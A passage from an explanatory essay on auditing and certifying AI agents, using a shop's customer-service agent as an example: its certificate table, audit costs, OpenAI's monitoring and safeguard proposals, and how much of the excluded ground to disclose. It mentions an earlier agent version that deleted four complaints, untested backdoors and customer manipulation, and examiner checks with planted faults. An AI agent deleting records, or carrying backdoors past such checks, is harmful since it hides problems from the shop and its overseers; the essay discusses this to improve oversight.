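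| Earlier attempts | One; version 2.3 wrongly deleted four complaints |
| Bound on failure rate | Below 0.1% of similar conversations, with 95% confidence, if the examiner noticed every failure |
| Examiner's detection rate | Found 12 of 20 planted faults (95% interval 36% to 81%); wrongly flagged 1 of 20 sound agents |
| Exclusions | Backdoors, customers who try to manipulate the agent, other languages, intruders |
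| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if anyone changes the weights, system prompt, tools, permissions or filters, or if the shop finds a failure |

The bound covers only conversations like those in the sample, while the detection rate also reflects faults that would rarely appear in such a sample. The shop shouldn't multiply the two, but it should be less confident in a low bound from an examiner that missed 40% of the planted faults.

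The shop can use this certificate to make decisions, although it looks less impressive than the old one because it states that an earlier version failed and that the examiner might miss the next problem. The shop can have a person answer messages in French, ask for a retest before letting the agent send emails, and check the database more often after a courier strike.

### Cost and disclosure

A small developer could hardly afford even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, but those audits are priced for frontier companies, whose models can do much more damage. At ten cents a conversation, running a test of 3,000 conversations costs $300, so repeating it after each of 26 changes a year would cost about $8,000. The planted faults test the examiner rather than the product, so all the examiner's customers can share their cost.

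For frontier companies, delay may be a bigger problem than the price of an audit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its expanded monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A company that adopts such measures alone may lose ground to a less careful competitor. In December, OpenAI proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed threshold of ability. It argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but left open how anyone would enforce them.

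The other objection is that an honest list of exclusions helps attackers. If the certificate excludes messages in French, an attacker may well try French first. This is a serious concern for some weaknesses, and nobody should publish a working jailbreak or a backdoor's trigger. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A buyer could also see more of the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

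But the public version should name the broad categories that the examiner didn't test. An attacker can discover that the agent behaves badly in French by sending it a few messages, whereas the shop may not think to try French before connecting the agent to its database.
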